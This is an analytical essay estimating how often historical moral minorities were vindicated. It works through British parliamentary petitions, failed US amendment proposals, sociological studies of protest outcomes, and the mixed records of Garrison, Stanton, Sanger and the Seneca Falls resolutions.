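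None of these four demands won outright. Most people still eat meat, and most of the settlements broke up within a few years. Governments passed many Sunday laws and later dropped most of them. Britain has regulated animal experiments since 1876 but has never banned them. These reforms seem quaint largely because they failed, so it would be a mistake to generalize from their success rate of zero out of four. Mary Gove Nichols, another of Gura's seven, promoted the water cure, brown bread and equal rights for women. Nobody lists equal rights among Victorian oddities, because that demand eventually won.

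Thoreau called reformers "no doubt the true ancestors of the next generation" in lecture notes from 1844, which an editor assembled as *Reform and the Reformers*. Emerson similarly thought that one generation's speculations became the next generation's history. They were right about the abolitionists, but far fewer people in later generations shared the reformers' opposition to yeast.

### A million petitions

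Clerks in the British House of Commons compiled a much better list than Emerson's. *A Nation of Petitioners* (Miller 2024) reports that people sent the Commons over a million petitions on more than 33,000 issues between 1780 and 1918. From 1833 a committee counted the signatures, which came to about 165 million by 1918, though many people signed more than once. The clerks recorded each demand in the year it arrived, so its inclusion didn't depend on whether anyone cared about it a century later.

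Huzzey and Miller (2020) combined these records into a single count in *Petitions, Parliament and Political Culture*. In 1880, for example, the Commons received 1.5 million signatures on more than 250 issues, including about 80,000 against vivisection and more than 580,000 against Sunday licensing for alcohol.

The famous campaigns were a tiny share of the issues people petitioned about. Of the 29,562 issues recorded from 1833 to 1918, 84% drew ten petitions or fewer and 68% drew a hundred signatures or fewer. Only about 1% drew more than 100,000 signatures in a single session, but these mass campaigns, such as Chartism (the working-class movement for the vote), accounted for 72% of all signatures.

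Even some of the largest campaigns have faded from memory. Nearly 30% of all petitions after 1833 were about alcohol. In 1883 nearly 1.4 million people signed for a bill to restrict Sunday sales of alcohol, slightly more than had signed against slavery in 1833, though the population had grown by almost half. The largest total for any issue in any year was in 1912, when 2.3 million people signed against ending the Anglican Church's official status in Wales, which Parliament ended anyway.

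The 33,000 issues represent far fewer than 33,000 causes, because the clerks often counted one cause several times. Huzzey and Miller explain in *Public Petitions to the House of Commons, 1780-1918*, the guide to their data, that the clerks treated petitions for a bill, against it and for amending it as three separate issues, and counted a demand again if it came back the next year. The London Water Bill of 1902 produced seven issues in one session. If people petitioned both for and against letting a man marry his dead wife's sister every year from 1850 to 1907, that question alone would account for more than a hundred issues.

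Many entries contain no moral demand. Taxes, the economy, and transport and communications make up 38% of the issues after 1833, although the tax category includes some moral questions, such as the licensing of pubs. Other petitioners wanted help with a private wrong. Annabella Hubert, a Canadian, wrote repeatedly in the 1890s to complain that "ruffians" had driven her from her house and the local authorities had done nothing.

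Grouping the entries into causes means searching thousands of titles for particular words, and the obvious modern words can mislead. Beales found that between 1829 and 1850 Britons mostly used "reform" for changes to Parliament and rarely for factory laws or public health, where they preferred words such as "improvement", "amelioration" and "regulation". The index of one modern history of the factory movement lists scores of pages under "industrial reform", but Beales found a person of the time calling for "reform" on only one of them, a doubtful case, so a search for the word would miss most of the movement.

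The signature totals are also only rough measures of support. An 1883 committee report in Hansard, the record of parliamentary business, describes a petition from Whitehaven with 414 names, 121 of them in the same handwriting. The committee excluded all 121, though some may have been real people who couldn't write. The number of petitions also depended on tactics, not just on support. Supporters of a bill to let districts ban alcohol sent 15,808 petitions between 1869 and 1872, but only 35 in 1873, after the main temperance organization declared a break from petitioning.

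Finally, some causes never reached the Commons. Any British subject could petition, including women and people without the vote, but organizing a campaign cost money. One regional group opposed to the Contagious Diseases Acts, which authorized invasive inspections of suspected prostitutes, spent over £175 on petitions in 1884. The records also leave out petitions to the monarch, the House of Lords and local councils. A small group that discussed an unpopular view only among themselves would have left no record.

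### 27 out of 11,000

The record of proposed amendments to the U.S. Constitution is a similar list, which The Amendments Project's *About the Project* describes as "an archive of failures". Of more than 11,000 proposals, 27 were ratified, a rate that far understates how often moral minorities succeed.

The list contains many repeats because members often introduce identical resolutions on popular subjects, which is partly why the National Archives total that Blackerby cites is approximate. Rules that limited how many members could sponsor one resolution may also have increased the total. The most frequently introduced proposal is the Equal Rights Amendment, which would guarantee legal equality between the sexes. Members first introduced it in 1923, and two-thirds of each house had approved it by 1972, but too few states had ratified it by the 1982 deadline. In a count of proposals, this widely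 supported demand appears as a long series of failures.

Editors' decisions also changed the total. Herman Ames, the historian who compiled the first list in the 1890s, made separate entries for different subjects within a resolution and for attempts to change its wording. According to The Amendments Project's *About the Data*, he entered the Fifteenth Amendment 28 times. The project's researchers reduced those entries to one.

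The high legal bar also lowers the rate. Counting only the 33 amendments that Congress has sent to the states raises it to 82%, since 27 of them were ratified. Neither rate measures how often a new moral demand wins, because the demands behind those 33 amendments had already persuaded two-thirds of Congress.

Besides the proposals that made no moral demand, members of Congress introduced others mainly to please constituents or influence a debate. A 1938 proposal to ban drunkenness has a handwritten note at the bottom suggesting that Congress abolish Saturday nights as well.

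Excluding repeated proposals and those without moral content could raise the rate a great deal. Blackerby counts 17 ratified amendments that secure or expand individual rights, and Prohibition, also a moral demand, brings the successes to 18. If the 11,000 proposals contained 1,000 distinct demands, 300 of them moral, the success rate for moral demands would be 6%. The 1,000 and the 300 are guesses, and several of the 18 were hardly minority causes. The right to a jury trial, for instance, was already centuries old when the states added it to the Constitution.

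The Amendments Project also collected thousands of proposals that never reached Congress. Its researchers searched newspapers, party platforms and the records of Black conventions and women's rights conventions, where people without the vote could make demands. But they searched between 2020 and 2023, in collections that someone had chosen to preserve and digitize, so survivorship bias affects these proposals much more than the congressional records. The project also drew on a database of more than 500,000 petitions to Congress between 1789 and 1949, which is more like the British records and could support the same kind of count.

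### Estimating the causes on no list

Reformers compiled their own lists in the 1890s. W. D. P. Bliss, a Christian socialist clergyman, edited *The Encyclopedia of Social Reform* (1897), which covers subjects including anarchism, currency, prisons, trade unions and votes for women. The Associated Press of Reforms compiled its ninety questions in the same period. The compilers presumably favored causes they thought important, and nobody seems to have followed every entry on either list to its outcome.

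A historian with two lists of causes from the same period can estimate how many causes are missing from both. Ecologists use this method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one list has 60 causes, another has 50, and 20 appear on both. The first list then includes 40% of the second list's causes. If it also includes 40% of all the causes of the period, there were about 150 in total. Together the two lists name 90 different causes, so about 60 are missing from both.

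Chance alone gives this estimate a 95% interval of roughly 110 to 185. The bigger problem is that the method assumes the compilers worked independently. If they read the same newspapers or copied from each other, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. For example, if independent compilers would have had only 10 causes in common, the estimate should have been 300. If one compiler collected religious causes and the other labor causes, the lists will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high. The method also can't detect causes that had no chance of getting onto any list.

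The missing causes can change the success rate considerably. If 9 of the 90 known causes succeeded, the rate among them is 10%. If all the missing causes failed, the true rate is 6% if there were 150 causes in total and 3% if there were 300.

### Ten demands from 1833

In July 1833 the *Monthly Repository*, a British magazine with Unitarian roots, published *On Public Opinion as Shown by Petitions to Parliament*, which sorts the petitions that the Commons had received by 24 May. The table below follows up ten of its demands, as a small example of the work needed to trace a list from the time. They were chosen because they concern right and wrong more than money. A demand counts as adopted if Parliament later granted most of it. Endorsement is again a guess about present opinion, by the same rule as in the table of eleven demands.

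| Demand | Petitions | Signatures | Adoption | Endorsement today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish slavery in the colonies | 4,603 | 1,209,355 | yes, 1833 | yes |
| Enforce stricter observance of the Sabbath | 1,061 | 261,706 | only in part | no |
| Limit working hours in factories | 88 | 112,863 | yes, 1847 | yes |
| Stop lay patrons choosing Scottish parish ministers | 132 | 61,871 | yes, 1874 | no |
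| Remove the legal disabilities of Jews | 46 | 44,100 | yes, 1858 | yes |
| Make voting secret | 37 | 24,646 | yes, 1872 | yes |
| Let Protestant Dissenters marry without Anglican rites | 99 | 20,972 | yes, 1836 | yes |
| Repeal or change the 1830 act that made it easy to sell beer | 159 | 19,774 | yes, 1869 | no |
| Withdraw the new system of state schools in Ireland | 12 | 11,082 | no | no |
| Make the criminal law less severe | 13 | about 7,000 | yes, by 1861 | yes |
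| **Number vindicated** | | | **8 of 10** | **6 of 10** |

These rates are far too high to apply to moral minorities in general. Some of the ten demands probably had majority support by 1833. For example, more than 1.2 million people had signed petitions for the abolition of slavery, while the only petition against immediate abolition had 391 signatures. Two of the demands were also so vague that almost any change to the beer law or the criminal law would have granted part of what the petitioners wanted.

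The magazine's table also has only 38 topics, while the clerks had recorded 548 subjects by the end of the session. The gap is partly because the magazine stopped in May and grouped similar demands together, but many small causes must be missing. Suppose the full session included 100 distinct moral demands, and that 5% of the 90 that are not in the table above succeeded. The overall success rate would then be about 12% or 13%, not 80%.

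The choice of year also matters. The 1833 session was the first after the Reform Act of 1832, which had widened the vote and raised expectations of further change. The two large campaigns of 1880 did much worse. Parliament never banned vivisection. It closed Welsh pubs on Sundays in 1881, but Welsh districts began voting to reopen them in 1961, and England never had a general Sunday closing law. Anyone who picks a year or a set of demands today also knows roughly how things turned out, and can easily favor one result without meaning to.

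A historian could avoid most of these problems by sampling at random from all 33,000 issues. But a cause that people petitioned about for twenty years has at least twenty entries, so a random draw would be at least twenty times as likely to pick it as a cause with one entry. Entering each cause once, in the year it first appears, would fix this. Two people could then decide separately which of the sampled causes made a moral demand and had only minority support, before anyone looked up the outcomes. If 300 causes qualified and 15 had succeeded, the estimated success rate would be 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 8%.

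## Success rates in research on social movements

Nobody seems to have drawn a random sample of causes from the British petitions, but the American sociologist William Gamson drew one of protest groups. His book *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) traces 53 groups that challenged powerful opponents in the United States between 1800 and 1945. About half of them won most of what they sought. Sociologists had written much more about why people protest than about what protest achieves, and Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, calls Gamson's study the first and most systematic attempt he knew of to explain the results of protest.

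Whether a 50% success rate among protest groups suggests a similar rate among moral minorities depends on which groups Gamson sampled and what he counted as winning.

### Fifty-three groups and four outcomes

According to *What Works?* (Fuller 2005), a review of research on nonviolent protest, Gamson selected his groups at random from the hundreds that had existed. This kept him from picking groups that suited his argument, but it didn't remove survivorship bias. He relied on secondary sources and used original documents only as a last resort, as he acknowledges in the working paper *Three Perspectives on Three Books* (Williams, Gamson and Tilly 1981). Groups that no historian had written about were therefore hard to study. If historians were three times as likely to write about a successful group as about a failed one, a 49% success rate among the groups they covered would mean a true rate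 of about 24%. If they were nine times as likely, the true rate would be about 10%.

Gamson asked two questions about each group. One was whether its opponents came to accept it as a legitimate voice for the people it claimed to represent. The other was whether those people gained new advantages during the campaign or its aftermath. An employer who agrees to negotiate with a union has accepted it, and a wage rise is a new advantage. Combining the two answers gives four outcomes:

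| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents accepted the group | Full response | Co-optation |
| Opponents did not accept the group | Preemption | Collapse |

Fuller reports that 26 of the 53 groups (49%) won most or all of the new advantages they sought. Those 26 got either a full response or preemption, and the other 27 ended in co-optation or collapse. Giugni notes that Gamson made little further use of these four outcomes and mostly analyzed acceptance and new advantages separately.

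New advantages are the closer match to adoption. In a preemption, opponents grant the demand but still refuse to deal with the people who made it, so a minority can win its cause and remain despised. In a co-optation, opponents give the leaders a role in decisions but give their supporters nothing. Someone estimating a vindication rate should count preemption as a success and co-optation as a failure.

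A new advantage isn't always a moral victory. Workers can win higher wages without changing anyone's mind about what employers owe them. Not all the groups held views that most people rejected, either. A demand with majority support could still meet fierce resistance from the few people who had to pay for it.

Gamson's measure can also miss late victories. If a group gave up in 1840 and its demand became law in 1920, the law came too long after the campaign to count. The 49% is therefore the share of organizations that succeeded fairly promptly, and the share of their causes that eventually succeeded could be higher or lower.

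With 53 independent cases, the 95% confidence interval around 49% would run from about 36% to 62%. The cases weren't independent, though, which was one of the main criticisms of the study.

### What the critics changed

The sociologist Morris Zelditch pointed out in 1978 that one group's success may depend on the fate of other groups in the sample. He and another critic, Jack Goldstone, also objected to the large number of trade unions in it. The Wagner Act of 1935, which required employers to bargain with the unions their workers chose, could have given several unions acceptance at once. Counting each as a separate success would repeat the mistake of separately counting 60 societies that won the same victory together.

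Including unions could also raise or lower the overall success rate. If, hypothetically, 20 of the 53 groups were unions and 14 of those succeeded, then only 12 of the other 33 did, or 36%. The rate without unions is more relevant to moral minorities, since most wage disputes have little in common with the campaigns against slavery or dueling.

Other critics said that Gamson hadn't separated a group's objective success from its members' opinion of how they had done, and that he had paid too little attention to change over time. They also objected that his tables compared only two variables at a time. For example, he compared groups that used violence with groups that didn't, but fewer than 30% of the 53 groups, at most 15, had any violent encounters. Those that fought back did slightly better than average, and those that were passive victims of attacks all failed. Gamson explicitly declined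 to conclude that violence works. By 1981 he was complaining, in the paper by Williams and colleagues, that other scholars had cited the result without his qualifications. In the same paper the sociologist Charles Tilly warned that sociologists' habits of citation can turn fragile findings into accepted facts, and this could easily happen to the 49% as well.

Gamson published his complete data, so other researchers could check his work. The results differ most on whether protesters control their own fate:

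- Steedly and Foley (1979) used statistical methods that weigh several factors at once. The best predictor of success was that a group did not aim to displace its opponents, followed by the number of its allies, the absence of internal factions, specific and limited goals, and a willingness to use sanctions.
- Goldstone (1980) found that organization and tactics had no effect. In his model the timing of success was independent of both, and he argued that broad national crises decided when groups won.
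- Frey and colleagues (1992) ran their analysis on three versions of the sample: Gamson's original, one with Goldstone's changes and one with their own. Displacement goals and factions both made new advantages less likely. They concluded that a good model would need to include strategy and circumstances together.

The result about displacement is the most useful for estimating a vindication rate. A group has displacement goals if it wants to replace its opponent, for example by overthrowing a government instead of changing a law. Fuller says that revolutionary groups in the United States failed, as did early labor groups that wanted workers to take over companies, while unions that asked employers for concessions had some success. The 49% is thus an average over groups with modest demands, which often succeeded, and groups with sweeping demands, which rarely did. Abolition is hard to classify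 because its supporters didn't need to replace Congress but did want to end the slaveholders' whole way of life.

The result about factions is weaker evidence than it looks, because failure may cause factions when members of a struggling group start to blame one another. If so, a group that avoided quarrels might lose anyway.

If Goldstone is right, the effective sample is even smaller. Groups that happened to be campaigning when a crisis came would tend to win together, so 53 outcomes might reflect only a few crises. A group's success would also be weak evidence of how well it had argued its case. Goldstone and Gamson were arguing about organization, tactics and circumstances, and neither asked whether groups with better moral arguments won more often.

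### Why sociologists stopped counting successes

Giugni thought the word "success" was itself a problem, because people in the same movement want different things, participants and outsiders judge the same result differently, and movements bring about changes that none of their members intended. Some campaigns also aim only to prevent a change, and Giugni cited the political scientist Hanspeter Kriesi's distinction between winning new advantages and preventing new disadvantages. Gamson's measure fits the second kind of campaign poorly, because a group that prevents a change has succeeded without gaining anything new.

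The Townsend movement is a common example of a failure that achieved a lot. From 1934 its members asked the government to pay every American aged sixty or over $200 a month, funded by a sales tax. They never got this plan, but according to the textbook chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements* they influenced the Social Security Act of 1935. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) reports that the organization gained almost a million members very quickly but couldn't present coherent testimony to Congress. Its opponents also used the $200 figure to turn the public against a more modest pension bill that the movement sponsored. As with the Child Labor Amendment, whether the movement succeeded depends on which demand is counted, the $200 pension or public pensions for old people, which became law.

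Amenta and colleagues say that scholars of political outcomes have largely dropped or modified Gamson's measures for reasons like these. Most now ask how much a movement influenced politics, and whether the people it claims to represent benefited. Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles that five leading sociology journals published between 2001 and 2009, covering 54 movements or organizations. Researchers found at least one positive link between the movement and a political outcome in 50 of the 54 cases. Influence was strong in 18 cases, moderate in 20, weak in 12 and absent in 3. It was negative in the remaining case, the Ku Klux Klan, because the us-against-them message that attracted members hurt the Klan's influence on elections.

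Movements had strong or moderate influence in 70% of the cases, but the share varies greatly by kind of movement. The groupings in this table add up the counts that Amenta and colleagues give for each family of movements.

| Movements | Cases | Strong or moderate influence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor, Black civil rights, feminism | 24 | 21 | 88% |
| Nativist, environmental, antiwar, other civil rights, Christian Right, lesbian and gay | 19 | 7 | 37% |
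| Other and non-American | 11 | 10 | 91% |
| **All** | **54** | **38** | **70%** |

The three movements in the first row are among the four that the *New York Times* covered most in the twentieth century, and they account for almost half the cases. Researchers who study the most famous movements will find a lot of influence, partly because influence helps make a movement famous. The share falls to 37% for the less prominent American movements in the second row, and even these were large enough to attract sociologists. The 91% in the third row is harder to explain. Journals may be more willing to publish a study of an unfamiliar movement if the movement had an effect.

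These articles also cover short periods. Only one of the three studies of the lesbian and gay movement found more than weak influence, yet same-sex marriage became legal throughout the United States in 2015. Of the 54 cases, 40 concern a single policy, so a movement could be rated influential for affecting one law even if it failed to get most of what it wanted.

Kolb's *Protest and Opportunities*, a book on the political effects of movements, describes the same bias in research on opposition to nuclear power. Comparative studies often include France, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States, where protest was strong, and much less often Belgium, Canada, Luxembourg and Japan, where it was weak. Kolb adds that detailed studies of failed movements are very rare. Here the survivorship bias comes from researchers' own choice of cases. *Social Movement Impact and Success*, a book chapter,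 states that winning is neither the only outcome of movement activity nor the most common one, though someone who read only the journal articles would probably conclude that it is the most common.

### Whether the movement caused the change

Sociologists disagree widely about how much movements matter. Amenta and colleagues cite some scholars who credit movements with most major political change and others who think movements rarely have much influence. The disagreement has lasted partly because it's hard to tell what would have happened without a movement.

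Between 1956 and 1979, the American women's movement grew and Congress paid more attention to laws on women's issues. *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond* (Suh, 2012) describes a study by Soule and colleagues which found that the movement's growth did not cause the increase in attention. More women were taking paid jobs, which both helped the movement and improved women's status.

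Groups sometimes benefit from a change they hardly campaigned for. Amenta and colleagues describe research by the sociologist John Skrentny on affirmative action rules at the US Labor Department. Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians gained from the rules although their organizations had made little effort to be included. White ethnic groups did campaign for inclusion but failed because of how policymakers perceived them.

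Even studies of the same movement can reach opposite conclusions. Kolb compares two studies of the civil rights movement's effect on equal employment laws. Paul Burstein found that protest had no influence, while Wayne Santoro found a strong influence. Burstein measured how many members of Congress sponsored the bills, and Santoro measured how comprehensive the bills were, so both could be right.

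The order of events can sometimes help show whether a movement caused a change. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* reports that three-quarters of the large increase in Black voter turnout in the South during the civil rights movement came before the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which suggests that federal law was not the main cause. The increase was largest among people with a stronger Black consciousness, less trust in the government and more confidence that they could change things. That pattern fits the view that the movement persuaded people to vote, though it doesn't rule out other causes.

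A vindication rate based on adoption mostly avoids this difficulty, because a cause counts as a success regardless of who deserves the credit. The difficulty remains for a donor who wants to know whether funding a campaign would make a difference.

Sociologists' move from studying success to studying influence has also made their recent findings less useful for estimating vindication, because a movement's influence can differ from whether its demands were adopted. The Townsend movement had influence but didn't get its plan adopted, while the beneficiaries of the Labor Department's rules got what they wanted without much influence. If 70% of movements were influential, the share whose demands became law could be higher or lower.

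Suh argues that searching for one general model of movement outcomes is futile, and that researchers should study how several causes combined in a particular time and place. One can still calculate the share of past groups that won, as Gamson did, without knowing why they won. But Suh's argument is a reason to doubt that the share would be the same for a new cause in a different century.

### Campaigns to bring down governments

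The success rates now quoted most often come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They found that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. The campaigns sought to remove a government, expel an occupying power or break away from a state. A campaign counted as a success if it reached its stated goal fairly soon and had a discernible effect on the result.

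Those figures help compare violent with nonviolent resistance, though critics dispute how much of the gap is due to the choice of method. They are a poor guide to how often moral minorities win, partly because the participants may not have held a minority view. Under a dictatorship, many people may agree with the protesters but be too afraid to join them, so the dictator's fall can be a victory for the majority. The Pennsylvania petitioners of 1790, by contrast, could speak freely in Philadelphia but had little support in much of the country.

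Chenoweth and Stephan also included only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants, and they acknowledged that their sources probably missed campaigns that governments crushed early. Most issues in the British petition records drew 100 signatures or fewer, so a success rate for mass campaigns can't be applied to causes that small.

The campaigns' demands also differ in kind from those of dissenting moral minorities. People can agree that a ruler must go while disagreeing about almost every moral question, including what should replace him. The Iranian Revolution of 1979 included liberals, communists and clerics, and the new government went on to suppress many of the people who had helped bring it to power. The revolution counts as a successful nonviolent campaign because the Shah fell, regardless of whether any of these groups was right.

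Success rates have also changed over time. Chenoweth's 2020 article in the *Journal of Democracy* extended the record to 2019 and covered more than 600 campaigns. Over the whole period, about half of the nonviolent campaigns and a quarter of the violent ones still succeeded. But among campaigns since 2010, fewer than 34% of the nonviolent ones and only about 8% of the violent ones had succeeded. Chenoweth suggested that recent movements had relied too much on street demonstrations and had drawn smaller crowds relative to the population, and that governments had learned how to respond. An estimate of 53% for a nonviolent campaign in the 2010s would therefore have been much too high, even though the reference class was a good match.

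### Scoring a list from Wikipedia

In January 2019, users of the forum LessWrong tried a quicker method, drawing random samples from Wikipedia's list of 110 social movements and scoring how each sampled movement had turned out. This is more relevant to moral minorities than a count of revolutions, because the list includes movements on many moral and political issues.

One user scored 28 movements:

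| Score | Movements |
|---|---|
| Total victory | 1 |
| Major success | 8 |
| Partial success | 8 |
| Unclear | 9 |
| Failed or repudiated | 2 |

Another user, Nuño Sempere, scored 25 and judged 16% clearly effective, 40% partly effective and 44% not effective.

On a strict standard, about a third of the first coder's movements succeeded, compared with about a sixth of Sempere's. Samples this small could differ that much by chance, and the coders also used different scales. The failure rates look further apart, at 2 of 28 and 11 of 25, but the first coder had a category for unclear cases and Sempere didn't. If all nine unclear cases were failures, the first coder's failure rate would be 39%, close to Sempere's 44%. The movements in the two samples may therefore have had similar outcomes, with the coders differing mainly in how they classified movements whose effects were hard to find.

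A few people did the exercise in a short time, and it would be unfair to judge it by the standards of a research project, but its results have the same weakness as the sociologists' case studies. A movement gets onto Wikipedia's list only if somebody remembers it and thinks it important enough to add. The Associated Press of Reforms asked about ninety reforms in the 1890s alone, so a list of 110 movements from all periods and countries must leave out nearly all of them. Sempere's 16% is also based on 4 movements, which gives a 95% interval from about 6% to 35% even if the list were perfect.

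The scores depend on reputation, too. A coder who spends a few minutes on each movement has to rely on what other people say it achieved, and activists have reasons to exaggerate. In *Claiming Credit*, Meyer (2000) describes movement success as socially constructed, meaning that it depends partly on who persuades others of their account of events. Suh quotes Meyer's later remark that there is "no automatic relationship" between what a movement achieved and what people credit it with.

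A larger problem is that the first coder scored both the pro-life and pro-choice movements as major successes. This is a reasonable judgment about effectiveness. In January 2019 *Roe v. Wade* still protected abortion throughout the United States, but many states had passed restrictions on it. Each movement had large organizations and had influenced a major political party.

But the pro-life and pro-choice movements make contradictory demands about whether the law should permit abortion, so at most one of them can be right about that. A scale that gives them the same high score can't be measuring correctness. The scores also depend on when they are assigned. In June 2022 the Supreme Court overturned *Roe*, and several states soon banned most abortions. A coder working after that would probably score the pro-life movement higher and the pro-choice movement lower, although the moral arguments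 on both sides were much the same as before.

Scoring the movements for correctness wouldn't solve this. A coder who opposes abortion would count the pro-life movement as right and the pro-choice movement as wrong, and a coder who supports abortion rights would do the reverse, so each would record one success out of two. A coder who favored a compromise might count neither. A list of such opposing pairs would give a rate of 50% whichever side the coders took in each dispute.

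## Movements that were right on some issues and wrong on others

The scores for the two abortion movements treat each one as if it had a single demand, but most reformers had several. Horace Greeley, who edited the *New-York Tribune*, opposed slavery, the death penalty and coffee, according to The Nation. Counting causes instead of people or groups would give Greeley three entries, but the existing lists mostly name movements, so whoever scores them has to decide how to combine the verdicts on each movement's causes.

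### Garrison, Stanton and Sanger

William Lloyd Garrison founded the Boston abolitionist newspaper *The Liberator* in 1831. In its first issue he demanded immediate freedom for the slaves, apologized for having once accepted gradual abolition, and predicted that "posterity will bear testimony that I was right". Later generations have agreed with him about slavery. In December 1837 he announced that the paper would also support women's rights "to their utmost extent" and the cause of peace.

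Garrison's idea of peace went far beyond avoiding wars. He thought that every government rested on violence and that Christians should have no part in running one. The declaration he drafted the next year, which Teaching American History reprints as *Declaration of Sentiments Adopted by the Peace Convention*, condemned defensive wars, standing armies and war memorials. Its signers would not vote, hold office or sue a thief, because courts and legislatures rely on force. His followers called this doctrine non-resistance. Hardly anyone accepts it now, although he was as confident of its "certain and universal triumph" as he had been about abolition.

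Elizabeth Cady Stanton helped organize the first well-known American women's rights convention, at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848. Twenty years later she opposed the Fifteenth Amendment because it would protect Black men's right to vote but not women's. In her article "Manhood Suffrage", reprinted by the New-York Historical Society, she wrote that the only safe basis for a government is the equality of all citizens, "male and female, black and white". A few paragraphs later she asked what women would have to endure when "all the lower orders", among whom she listed Irish, Chinese and African men, made laws for them.

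Frederick Douglass, the formerly enslaved abolitionist who had supported Elizabeth Cady Stanton at Seneca Falls, criticized her opposition to the Fifteenth Amendment at a May 1869 meeting of the American Equal Rights Association. The National Park Service's *Why the Women's Rights Movement Split Over the 15th Amendment* quotes him as saying that for Black Americans the vote was "a matter of life and death". Stanton's ally Susan B. Anthony replied that if everyone couldn't have the vote at once, it should go "to the most intelligent first". The association broke up after the meeting. Most people now agree with Stanton about votes for women and with Douglass about the amendment.

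Margaret Sanger campaigned for contraception when distributing it was a crime. In *Birth Control and Racial Betterment* (1919), she argued that a woman had the right "regardless of all other considerations" to decide whether to have children. She also supported sterilizing people she called feeble-minded or insane, though she doubted that this would achieve much. In *The Eugenic Value of Birth Control Propaganda* (1921), she described the aims of her campaign as almost identical to those of eugenics, but she wanted parents to improve the race voluntarily. By 1932 she was asking the government for "a stern and rigid policy of sterilization, and segregation", in a passage that the Margaret Sanger Papers Project's *The Sanger-Hitler Equation* (2002) calls among the most extreme she wrote.

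In its *Statement About Margaret Sanger and PPMM's Mission*, an affiliate of Planned Parenthood, the organization Sanger founded, says her eugenic ideas were wrong "in 1916" and are wrong now, but acknowledges the benefit of her work for birth control.

### Four ways to score a movement

Suppose a movement made five demands. Most people today endorse three of them, reject one and are undecided about the last. The movement's score depends on the rule:

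| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Score only the best-known demand, which people endorse | 1 |
| Score every demand, counting the undecided one as a failure | 0.6 |
| Score every demand, leaving out the undecided one | 0.75 |
| Leave out the undecided one and give the rejected one four times the weight of the others | 0.43 |
| Score the movement's underlying principle | 0 or 1 |

A movement's best-known demand is the easiest to score, but it is often the best known because it succeeded. Suppose that each of a movement's five demands has an independent 30% chance of success, and that later generations remember a successful demand whenever there is one. At least one of the five succeeds 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), so a historian who scored only the remembered demand would report a success rate of 83% instead of 30%. This survivorship bias occurs within each movement, so it would remain even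 if the historian had a complete list of movements.

Weighting demands by importance seems reasonable, since ending slavery mattered much more than abolishing war memorials, but the weights are hard to choose. In December 1837 Garrison put abolition first and peace second. Nine months later, the peace declaration called universal peace "a still greater cause" than abolition. If abolition gets 50% of the weight, peace 30% and women's rights 20%, Garrison scores 0.7. Swapping the weights for abolition and peace lowers his score to 0.5. Weighting by the number of people affected would be less arbitrary, but the historian would still have to compare four million people freed from slavery with everyone who might die in a war.

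The fourth approach is to score the principle behind the demands. Garrison's principle might be that no human being may rule another by force, which most people reject because they think police and courts are necessary. Or it might be that everyone has the same natural rights, as he told a women's rights convention in resolutions reprinted by the Fair Use Repository. Most people endorse that. Both descriptions come from his own words, but he scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

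In Scientific American's *How 'Good' Social Movements Can Triumph over 'Bad' Ones*, two sociologists similarly judge a movement by the kind of change it seeks. By their test, good movements reduce inequality or extend rights to excluded groups, and bad ones tend to defend the exclusions. Stanton's 1869 campaign fits both descriptions because she wanted to extend the vote to women and to withhold it from more men until enough women had it. The test also assumes that more equality is always right, so it can't be used to check whether egalitarian movements were right more often than others.

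A historian counting causes should score each of a movement's settled demands and report how many are undecided. A score of 0.75 is informative if four of five demands are settled, but it provides very little information if only four of forty are, because the other 36 could still be vindicated or rejected.

### The Seneca Falls resolutions, one by one

Scoring every demand is harder than it sounds, because even the total is open to dispute. The National Park Service's *Report of the Woman's Rights Convention* reproduces the proceedings at Seneca Falls, including eleven resolutions read out on the first afternoon and a twelfth that Lucretia Mott proposed on the last evening. DuBois (2006), in *Reconstruction and the Battle for Woman Suffrage*, counts thirteen demands.

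The table shows whether each resolution calls for anyone to do or allow something, whether the United States has adopted it in law or in common practice, and whether most Americans endorse it today. The answers about current endorsement are again informed guesses. Mott's resolution has two rows because it contains two demands.

| Resolution | Adoption | Endorsement today |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Treat any law that conflicts with women's happiness as invalid | no | no |
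| 2. Treat laws that put women in an inferior position as invalid | yes | yes |
| 3. Recognize women as men's equals | yes | yes |
| 4. Inform women about the laws they live under | unclear | yes |
| 5. Encourage women to speak and teach in all religious assemblies | in part | yes |
| 6. Hold men and women to the same standards of behavior | in part | yes |
| 7. People who watch women on stage shouldn't object to women giving speeches | not a separate demand | not a separate demand |
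| 8. Let women move beyond their customary sphere | yes | yes |
| 9. Secure the vote for women | yes, 1920 | yes |
| 10. Equal rights follow from equal capabilities | not a demand | not a demand |
| 11. Let women teach morals and religion in public and in private | in part | yes |
| 12a. End men's monopoly of the pulpit | in part | yes |
| 12b. Give women an equal share in trades, professions and commerce | yes, in law | yes |
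| **Number vindicated** | **5 of 11** | **10 of 11** |

The convention scores 91% if its demands are judged by endorsement and 45% if they are judged by adoption, or 82% if demands adopted in part count as successes. Most of the partly adopted demands concern religion, because the Catholic Church and some large Protestant denominations still reserve the pulpit for men.

A coder could reasonably reverse several entries. Read literally, the first resolution would invalidate a tax that seriously harmed one woman's happiness, which few people would accept. A more charitable coder would treat it as a first draft of the second resolution and report 10 out of 10. Merging the overlapping resolutions leaves seven demands, because the second, third and eighth are all demands for general equality and three others are demands for a voice in religion. Americans endorse six of the seven (86%) and have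 fully adopted three (43%), so merging makes little difference here.

The tenth resolution gives a reason for the others rather than making a demand. It bases equal rights on men and women having the same capabilities. Many people who support equal rights today would reject that reason, because they think people with severe intellectual disabilities have human rights too. A table of demands doesn't show that the convention may have been right for a reason that later generations don't accept.

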